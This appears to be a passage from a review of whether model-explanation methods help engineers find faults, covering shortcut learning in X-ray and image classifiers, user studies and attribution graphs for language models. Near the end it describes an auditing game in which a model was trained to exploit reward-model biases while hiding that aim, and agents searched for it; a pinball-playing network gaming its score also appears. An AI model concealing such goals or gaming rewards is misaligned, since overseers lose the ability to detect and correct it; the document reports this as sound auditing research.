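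Those heatmaps would have been weak evidence on their own, because integrated gradients marked the watermark in Clark and colleagues' cat and dog test whether or not the network had learned to use it. But DeGrave and colleagues also edited the X-rays. When they swapped the side markers in one pair of positive and negative images, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their original value for the positive one (changes in log odds of +13.85 and −5.63). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their reported p-values imply that only four of those swaps had a larger effect on the negative image and none did on the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

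They also trained a separate pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive ones into negative. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The COVID-19 models usually classified the altered images as the opposite class. This is good evidence that the changes included what the models used, but because the networks made them all at once, it doesn't show how much each one mattered.

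The poor results on the Spanish images had already revealed a fault. The explanations showed what it was and gave a reason to doubt the remaining performance. In both collections, patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently from those without, so a model that relied on positioning would keep some of its accuracy in Spain for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is a plausible inference, but they didn't measure how well the models would do from the lungs alone.

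They responded with advice on collecting data, not a repaired model. For example, each hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, and clinicians should help identify possible shortcuts. Choosing hospitals in the same region isn't enough, because models trained only on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere. As for harm avoided, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, possibly just for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

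### From one heatmap to a whole dataset

Janizek told the Allen School that a faulty model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that its problems become clear only over many X-rays. Most people don't have the patience to look at thousands of heatmaps, so they need a way to choose which ones to look at.

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing a small, varied set of examples. Their procedure rates a feature as more important the more explanations it appears in and the more weight it has in them. It first picks the example whose explanation contains the features with the highest total importance. It then keeps adding the example whose explanation contributes the most importance from features not yet covered, until the set is as large as the user has time for. This works for text, where the same word can appear in many documents. They left photographs for later work because it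 is harder to say when patches from two photographs count as the same feature.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, grouped the heatmaps in a study of two classifiers for PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark of photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network and the other an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both seemed good at recognising horses, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100. The older model's score was slightly odd, because it did much worse than the network on other animals (49.6 against 74.0 for sheep).

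The researchers made heatmaps using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the model's output and works backwards, at each step dividing a unit's share of the output among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For the neural network, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. For the older model, they often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers erased the tag from one of these photographs, the older model no longer recognised the horse, but the change made almost no difference to the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model's answer changed to "horse".

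In the horse case, ordinary accuracy tests could not have revealed the fault, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the problem. The horse case is therefore better evidence that explanations can expose faults than the doctor and nurse case or the COVID-19 case.

Finding the tag meant examining heatmaps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues then developed spectral relevance analysis, which automates most of the search:

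1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a category.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid, such as 20 by 20, adding up the scores within each square.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
4. Work out how many well-separated clusters the links form.
5. Look at the heatmaps and images in each cluster, and decide what the model is relying on.

The fourth step gives the method its name. Let W be a table with a 1 for each linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a diagonal table of how many links each heatmap has. The method computes the eigenvalues of

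L = D − W

which are the numbers λ for which Lv = λv has a solution v other than zero. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate clusters. Suppose there are six heatmaps in two groups of three, and every heatmap is linked to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two clusters. Adding one link between the groups raises the second eigenvalue to about 0.44, but the next is still 3. That jump suggests that there are two clusters even though they now touch. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a version of L that adjusts for the number of links.)

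The analysis found four clusters in the older model's horse heatmaps: a horse with a rider, the tag in upright photographs, the tag in wide photographs, and hurdles and other parts of a riding competition. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag.

The method also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder model. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it to recognise them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this fault when they previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand.

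Spectral relevance analysis probably works best for faults like these, which affect some images and appear in a consistent place. Because it compares heatmaps square by square, it could miss a cue that moves around the picture. A shortcut that the model used in every image might produce a single cluster and no jump.

A person also has to decide which clusters are faults. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that played a pinball video game better than people do, although its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. They watched its games and saw that it nudged the table so that the ball kept crossing a high-scoring switch. This is sensible in the video game, but a real pinball machine would end the turn after a few hard shoves.

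### Grouping the errors

Slice discovery looks for groups of examples, called slices, that have something in common and on which a model does badly. It starts from the model's mistakes and needs no heatmaps. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Earlier work had found that such models relied on chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. The models therefore often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal.

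The Domino method has three steps. First, it represents each input as a list of numbers, using a network trained on inputs paired with text, so that a picture and its description get similar lists. Next, it groups the inputs using these lists, the correct labels and the model's predictions, which brings together similar inputs that the model gets wrong in similar ways. Finally, it uses the text half of the network to describe each group in words.

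Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice of the data on which a real or simulated model did badly. Domino identified the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the settings with real models, the true success rate may be somewhat higher, since finding a different weakness did not count as a success. Even so, an engineer who runs Domino and finds nothing has little reason to think the model is sound.

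Slice discovery also needs the model to make some mistakes, because it works by grouping them. In the COVID-19 collections, every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so the held-back data contained no positive X-ray with the negative collection's markers. A model could rely entirely on the markers and make no errors on that data, but a heatmap could still highlight the markers.

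It may be possible to find a problem in the data before training a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, published in 2023, tested whether networks built to detect one particular kind of shortcut could separate positive from negative X-rays. Sharpness and contrast were enough to do this in COVIDx, a dataset from the computer science community, but not in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, presents AutoQC, a free tool that checks large X-ray collections and suggests which images a person should review. The paper gives shortcuts such as text labels and patient positioning as one of the main reasons for such checks. Neither tool explains a model, and a shortcut in the data is only a risk until someone shows that a model uses it. But checking the data for a known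 type of shortcut can be simpler than interpreting heatmaps after training.

### How often does the search succeed?

The case histories show that an explanation can lead someone to a real fault. The horse and aeroplane cases are counterexamples to the textbook claim that explanations had no known success in debugging, at least when it comes to finding the fault.

The published cases don't show how often explanations expose faults. A team that studies a hundred heatmaps and finds nothing is unlikely to write a paper about it, and a team that misses a fault doesn't know it has anything to report. The cases are also skewed towards faults that are easy to see once someone points them out, such as a tag in a corner or snow under a wolf. Domino's 36% is a measured success rate, but it applies to known weaknesses and a method that doesn't use heatmaps.

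### Reading a story into a heatmap

A heatmap can make a model's strange mistake look sensible. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that a standard network had mislabelled and used Guided Grad-CAM to make one heatmap for the correct label and another for the network's answer. They concluded that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". Some of the mistakes came from ambiguous categories in the benchmark, and in those cases the engineer should fix the benchmark rather than the model.

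But a person may have supplied the explanation that seems reasonable. Guided Grad-CAM failed Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks, and its sharp outlines come largely from the photograph, so a viewer can usually find a recognisable object part and make up an explanation based on it.

Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows that a heatmap can highlight an object even when the model gives it almost no probability. They added faint noise to a photograph of a dog and a cat until the network was more than 99.99% sure that it showed an airliner. Grad-CAM heatmaps for "boxer" (the breed of dog) and "tiger cat" still located the animals, and the researchers present this as robustness to the noise. The network's last layers may well have still contained traces of a cat. However, someone who saw only the heatmap would think that the network had recognised the cat, when it had given "tiger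 cat" a probability of less than one in a quadrillion.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that looking for faults with tools such as Grad-CAM and LIME is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits one's expectations. The bias can also lead people to judge a model too favourably. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, a network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They argue that this should increase trust in the network, since the mistake wasn't unreasonable. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so the heatmap explains why the network answered "guitar" but not why it answered "electric". If the fretboard was the reason it answered "electric", covering it should lower the score for "electric guitar" more than the score for "acoustic guitar".

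## Do testers find more faults with explanations?

Explanations have helped testers find faults in some experiments, but the help is modest and most reliable when testers already know what to look for. Researchers measure this help by planting a fault in a model and checking whether explanations reveal it. Because they know what the fault is, they can count how often the search fails, which they can't learn from case histories.

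### Four planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four faults in image classifiers and examined the heatmaps that common feature attribution methods produced:

- They pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest.
- They gave the wrong label to 10% of the training images.
- They reset a trained network's parameters to random values, starting with the layer nearest the output.
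- They gave networks unfamiliar inputs, such as pictures of clothing for a network that had learned to read handwritten digits.

To confirm that the network with the pasted backgrounds relied on them, the researchers tested it on backgrounds with no animal. It gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time.

Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index, a measure of how alike two pictures look. Identical pictures score 1 and unrelated random ones score close to 0. For the pasted backgrounds, an ideal heatmap would mark only the background. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against that ideal, which is moderate agreement, and the other two scored below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues also report higher scores, from 0.78 to 0.98, but for those they adjusted the ideal using each method's own heatmap of the background without an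 animal. Each method was therefore partly compared with its own output. One method scored 0.98 on the adjusted comparison and 0.075 on the original one.

The heatmaps were little use for finding wrong labels. For a given training image, the researchers made one heatmap from a network that had learned the correct label and another from a network that had learned the wrong one. The two heatmaps had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method. This is not very surprising, because a heatmap shows only which parts of an image matter, and a network that has memorised a photograph of a dog as "bird" may well use the same parts as a network that labels it "dog".

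Influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects the model, seem better suited to finding wrong labels. In a small trial, the researchers ranked each training image by its influence on the network's error for that same image. An engineer working down the list would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set to reach a mislabelled image, compared with about half in a random order. The trial covered only 50 images, and the researchers call for much more testing.

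Resetting the parameters again barely changed the heatmaps from guided backpropagation and similar methods, confirming the earlier sanity checks. In the test with unfamiliar inputs, a network trained on digits and one trained on clothing gave plain gradient heatmaps that looked fairly similar (0.70) for a picture of clothing. But the two networks ranked the pixels in unrelated orders, with a correlation of about 0.001. A person judging the heatmaps by eye could miss that difference, though a program could detect it easily.

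### Fifty-four testers

The same researchers then asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs, each shown with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The heatmaps came from the plain gradient, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

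| Median rating | Sound model | Spurious backgrounds | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, but said they did so mainly because its predictions were wrong. The researchers had randomised every training label, a far more severe fault than the 10% of wrong labels in the earlier test. Testers also relied on predictions to reject both a model with a reset top layer and a sound model that had to classify breeds missing from its training data, so they could have rejected all three models without the heatmaps.

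The model with spurious backgrounds was a harder test. Each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees, and the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the model's predictions were probably right most of the time and did little to reveal the fault. Most testers said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. With the gradient and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2, compared with 4 for the sound model.

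Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that the testers were less certain about this model than about the others, and that some still recommended it. That is fair, but a fall from 4 to 2 is also a sign that heatmaps can help. It isn't proof, because the study had no group without heatmaps. A tester who noticed that every beagle stood in front of a canyon might have become suspicious without seeing a heatmap.

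Integrated gradients did not help. Testers who used them slightly preferred the spurious model, giving it an average of 3.05 and the sound model 2.81. Yet He and colleagues, who planted trigger patterns to test how faithful different methods are, list integrated gradients among the methods that work well. They also claim that choosing a more faithful method makes debugging more successful. That may be true for a program that processes the scores, but the 54 testers had to look at a picture, which can be hard to read even when it is faithful.

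### Signals that the tester doesn't suspect

An engineer might receive a model that estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand, without knowing that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help her discover this. Explanations seemed to have exposed spurious signals in famous cases, but people in experiments struggled to use them. The researchers suspected the findings differed because the successes had mostly involved signals that someone already had in mind.

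They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in the images of a single category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the signal, they defined a spurious score. If F(x) is the model's answer for an image x, and j is the category that has the signal in training, then

spurious score = P(F(x with the signal added) = j, given that F(x) ≠ j)

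Suppose the model puts 200 untagged X-rays in categories other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 180 of them. The score is 180/200 = 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every category.

They then used three measures of how well an explanation method reveals the signal. For heatmaps, each measure is a structural similarity:

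- Known-signal detection compares the spurious model's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the spurious model's heatmap for an untagged image with the normal model's heatmap for the same image. Despite the name, a high value is bad, because it means that the faulty model looks just like a sound one.
- The false alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for a tagged image. A high value is bad, because it means that the heatmap would make a sound model look faulty.

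A variant of the false alarm measure compares the normal model's heatmap for a tagged image directly with the ideal one. These were the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
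| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The heatmaps mark the tag whether or not the model relies on it. In the dog photographs, the gradient heatmaps for the normal model matched the ideal "tag only" heatmap slightly better than those for the spurious model (0.76 against 0.71). Clark and colleagues later found the same problem with watermarks. A tag is a small, sharp object on a plain background, and many methods seem to highlight such objects whatever the model has learned.

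The results for "cause for concern" are less clear than the paper's conclusion suggests. By the researchers' rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity. Apart from guided backpropagation, the methods therefore gave visibly different heatmaps for the spurious and normal models, even on untagged images. But the engineer has only one model and nothing to compare it with. Even if its heatmaps looked odd to her, they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't in the image.

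None of the heatmap methods revealed the blurred background well. Known-signal detection was between 0.13 and 0.21 on hand X-rays, and no higher than 0.35 on any of the three tasks. A heatmap can't mark a blur separately from the rest of the background, because the blur has no location of its own.

The other kinds of explanation had a different weakness, which was that they depended on the user knowing what to look for. TCAV, which tests whether a category depends on a chosen concept, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and did not wrongly detect them in the normal models. It couldn't detect the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for the spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart. Influence functions pointed to tagged training images only if the user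 started from a tagged test image. An existing program proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but its first step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

In this study, "unknown" can mean that an engineer doesn't suspect the tag or that she has no images containing it. The cause for concern measure assumes both. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't suspect the copyright tag in the horse photographs either, but about a fifth of those photographs contained it, so it eventually showed up in the heatmaps. An engineer with access to the training data would probably find the hospital tag in the same way, although she would then have to tell a real dependence from a false alarm.

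### Two hundred testers, with and without a warning

In the second part of the 2022 study, 200 people rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale. A randomly chosen group received a warning about possible spurious signals. Some testers saw only the predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or the most influential training images.

| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
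|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three explanations lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a median of 3 means that at least half the testers chose 3 or higher, so their ratings would not have given a company a clear reason to hold the model back. Testers who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a median rating of 3, which suggests that this explanation made them warier in general and didn't help them find the fault.

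Only the warned testers who used TCAV gave the spurious model a 2. They were in an unusually good position, because they knew that spurious signals might be present and had a score for this one. But they gave the normal model only a 3, so the gap between the two models was one point, the same as for testers who used TCAV without a warning.

Any single cell of the table is weak evidence, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse and don't show how much the testers disagreed. For example, warned testers with no explanation preferred the spurious model to the normal one, with medians of 4 and 3, which is hard to explain.

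### Predicting what a model will do

A tester who understands a model's faults should be able to predict where it will go wrong. Researchers call this simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when they have its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and predicts what the model would do if the input changed.

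*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with visual question answering, the task Selvaraju and colleagues had used for their example of a weak model. The model's answers followed patterns that a person could learn. For instance, if someone asked about the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour in the photograph. Each of 280 online workers considered one question, such as "What time is it?", for 100 different photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted which of 1,000 possible answers it would give.

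For some workers, the first 50 photographs were a training phase in which they found out straight after each prediction whether they had been right. This feedback helped a great deal on the 50 photographs that followed:

| | Simple baseline | No feedback | Feedback in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether the model is right | 58.3% (always "right") | 62.7% | 75.8% |
| Predicting the exact answer | 31.4% (most common answer to that question) | 21.3% | 51.1% |

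The researchers then added explanations: Grad-CAM heatmaps, maps of the words and image regions that the model gave most weight to, or bars showing its confidence in its top five answers. None of these significantly helped workers, whether or not they also got feedback. After trying the task themselves, the researchers remarked that it was easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

The heatmaps may still have contained useful information. Small networks trained to predict the model's failures were right 73% of the time when given the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap, compared with 65% when given the question and the photograph. If the heatmaps did contain useful information, the workers either couldn't see it or had already learned most of it from the feedback.

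Later experiments on image classifiers were no more encouraging. Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that heatmaps helped people understand a classifier's behaviour somewhat better but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images, according to the 2020 debugging study. The 2022 study cites a large experiment by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which feature attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. This comparison is demanding but fair, because similar images are easy to find and don't require a theory of what counts as a feature's contribution.

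Explanations can even make people worse at predicting a model's decisions. In an experiment described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people learned to predict the decisions of several image classifiers, including a biased one that sorted huskies from wolves. Some studied examples with uninformative explanations, which reduced their ability to predict the classifier's decisions. People evidently use the explanations they get, so a method that often gives misleading ones could do harm.

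The clearest recent result in favour of explanations comes from a study of language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used counterfactual simulation with yes-or-no questions. For example, a person might learn how a model answered "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and then predict its answer for a sports car. Participants predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer. Even an unfaithful explanation could help in this way because, unlike a heatmap, it can give the reader a fact that the model is likely to use again, such as the cheetah's top speed.

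Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because participants made predictions first without explanations and then with them. The study also had no group that received feedback instead of explanations, and explanations failed that comparison in 2018.

Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models in place of the human participants. The explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker model and 0.15 for a stronger one. These gains may be weak evidence about people. On one type of question, the weaker model's accuracy started at only 0.405, worse than tossing a coin, presumably because it could decline to guess and each refusal counted as a miss. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models used in this way can bypass the explanation. A study that relies on them could then credit an explanation with a success the language model achieved another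 way, or miss a real difference between two explanations.

### How fair are these tests?

One objection to these experiments is that the participants had not built the models, and many knew little about machine learning. In the 200-person study, 99 reported limited familiarity with it or none, although 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners. The online workers who predicted a model's answers were lay people. Even the experts could only look at what the researchers gave them, whereas DeGrave and colleagues exposed the faults in the COVID-19 models by editing X-rays and running the models again. The experiments are therefore decent evidence of what such a mixed group can find by inspecting explanations, but weak evidence of what a developer can achieve by combining explanations with follow-up tests.

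The task may also have given testers less reason to use the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on the predictions because they could recognise dog breeds for themselves. Testers who can't tell whether a prediction is right, for example on an unfamiliar kind of medical scan, might pay more attention to the heatmap, but they would also be less able to tell whether it highlighted something sensible.

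Most of these experiments used images, but the results for other kinds of data are not much better. The 2022 study reports that when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) gave participants a simple linear model of house prices with all its weights visible, participants still struggled to find its mistakes. In text, Bastings and colleagues (2021) found that whether a feature attribution method reveals a planted shortcut depends on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. These methods may therefore work in some cases, but engineers can't rely on any one of them in general.

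Even accurate information about a model can distract people from its faults. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) deliberately built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam for lawyers and that everyone else would pass. They showed 83 people the profiles of eight candidates with the model's predictions. In the group with the least additional information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that also saw accuracy statistics, or those statistics plus charts and similar candidates. Nobody worked out the full rule. The study is evidence against the idea that more information about a model is always better, but not against feature attribution, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have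 exposed the model.

Results for audio are more hopeful. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, cut out the segments of sound that best explained a classifier's decisions, had several language models describe them, and used another language model to pick out recurring ideas. On datasets where they controlled which spurious correlations were present, this reliably revealed the shortcuts, such as a model using laughter to recognise applause, without anyone having to name them in advance. A person would still have to judge whether a recurring sound was a fault, and the experiment didn't test how well people do that.

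The most important objection is that explanations may be meant for testing a suspicion rather than raising one. Many experiments test them that way. For example, *DEXTER* (2025) generates written reports on image classifiers, and participants in its user study were asked directly how well each report reflected the presence or absence of a planted gender bias. The 2022 results partly support the objection, because TCAV did find visible signals when the researchers tested for them. Heatmaps are harder to defend even for testing a suspicion, because they also marked the hospital tag for models without the fault.

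Someone who already suspects a tag can test for it directly, as with the cow detector and the grass. Adebayo and colleagues did this with the spurious score to confirm that their planted faults had worked. An explanation would be more valuable if it led someone to suspect the tag in the first place, but the human testers did poorly at that task.

Software can also raise suspicions without explanations, by testing a long list of possible cues. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For each cue, it takes training texts whose correct label is not the one associated with the cue, and checks whether the model wrongly gives them the associated label more often when they contain the cue. Suppose the cue is the word "director" and the associated label is "positive review". If the model wrongly labels as positive 20% of 200 negative reviews with that word, but only 8% of 2,000 negative reviews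 without it, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (z ≈ 5.6). UNMASK then uses altered texts to further test the cues that pass this screen.

This kind of screening needs examples in which the cue and the label disagree. Like slice discovery, it could therefore have missed the side markers in the COVID-19 collections.

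## How do explanations help diagnose language models?

A classifier gives a single answer, so an engineer can ask which parts of the input raised that answer's score. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. To diagnose a bad answer, researchers often look beyond the prompt to the model's internal features, its training data, or the reasoning that many models write out before answering. This work has produced some convincing diagnoses, but when researchers have compared such explanations with an easier method, such as questioning the model, the easier method has usually done at least as well.

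### What a heatmap of the prompt leaves out

A feature attribution method has to score each token of a prompt separately for every token of the answer. A prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 300 require 150,000 scores, plus another 44,850 for the influence of earlier answer tokens on later ones. Adding these scores up into one heatmap would hide where the answer went wrong.

The cause may lie outside the prompt. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt or from retrieved documents, from parametric knowledge, which the model holds in its parameters. A heatmap of the prompt can't show parametric knowledge. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from earlier work in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The fault lay in the data for its fine-tuning,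 the extra training that adapts a model after its main training. Some prompts in that data had been translated into English, but their answers were still in the original language.

A heatmap also omits the steps between input and output. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A heatmap would probably highlight "capital" and "Dallas" whether the model first identified the state as Texas or had memorised a similar sentence.

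### Tracing the steps in between

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such steps with attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to an output token, and which other features activated them. The method, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces, has five steps:

1. Researchers train a replacement for the parts of the network that process each token position separately. This replacement, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate the network's computation and not just to rewrite its activations.
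2. They run the prompt through the replacement and add a correction wherever its results differ from the original's. They copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions.
3. They choose one token of the answer and work backwards, calculating how much each feature contributed to that token and to other features.
4. They discard the weak contributions and group features with related meanings by hand.
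5. They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may not work like the original. For the Dallas prompt, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and also directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, alongside a shortcut.

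A graph explains only one token, so researchers have to choose the token that matters in a long answer. This is easiest when one token largely determines what follows. For example, Claude's refusals begin with "I apologize", so the researchers trace the "I" to learn why Claude refused.

### A made-up answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Karpathy works in the same field, which explains the choice of title but not why the model answered at all. When the researchers asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model replied that it couldn't name one with confidence.

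They started with simpler questions. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of him. The graph for that apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. The features that activated them respond to almost any conversation between a person and an assistant, so declining seemed to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect. But when they asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features.

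This suggested a diagnosis. Perhaps Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate the "known answer" features, even though the model didn't know any of his papers. The researchers found that several of these features were indeed active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They then changed the features and watched the answers:

- For Karpathy, suppressing the "known answer" features strengthened the "can't answer" features, and with enough suppression the model declined to answer.
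- For Batson, activating the "known answer" features made the model invent an answer.
- For Batkin, activating them made the model name an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.
- For Jordan, suppressing them sometimes made the model reply with a word that suggested doubt, such as "Hypothetical".

All four results fit the diagnosis, but it is probably incomplete. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their natural levels to get these effects. Based on the graph, they had also expected that activating the "unfamiliar name" features would make the model decline the question about Jordan, but this wasn't enough.

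A simpler experiment would have produced most of this diagnosis. The contrast between Karpathy and Batson already suggests that familiar names cause trouble, and an engineer could check this by asking the model about a hundred researchers of varying fame. The graph adds a mechanism, which is that the model declines by default and a familiar name switches this off. An engineer who knew this would look for the fault in whatever stops the model from declining, not in how it recalls titles.

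### How often do attribution graphs work?

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the cases they published come from the successes. When the method works, an experienced user can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours, though follow-up tests can take longer.

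The method has two limitations that matter for diagnosis. It doesn't explain why a feature failed to activate, yet many faults are omissions, such as a missing refusal. It also can't show why the model used one part of the prompt and not another, because it copies the attention patterns. The researchers warn that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that the model was safe.

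They also believe they would not have guessed many of their findings in advance. That may be true, but it is only an impression because they didn't write down their guesses beforehand.

### Looking for a planted goal

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score answers during training. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the training data included documents about a fictional study of these biases. The team then trained the model directly to act on some of them, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also started to act on biases that appeared only in the documents, for instance by following a poem with a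 verse about the poem.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four human teams in the game found the hidden goal. People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic project, therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

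Interpretability tools and semantic search through the training data were key to winning the game, so explanations gave the agents something that conversation alone didn't. However, the researchers developed the agents on the same game they used to test them, so the success rates may be too optimistic.

Lindsey and colleagues also built attribution graphs for the model from this game. One feature represented the biases in the fictional study. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing it and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. For the chocolate habit, however, most of the push towards "chocolate" came from features unrelated to the biases. The researchers already knew the hidden goal, so this work didn't test whether the graphs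 could uncover an unknown fault.

### Fifty-six planted behaviours

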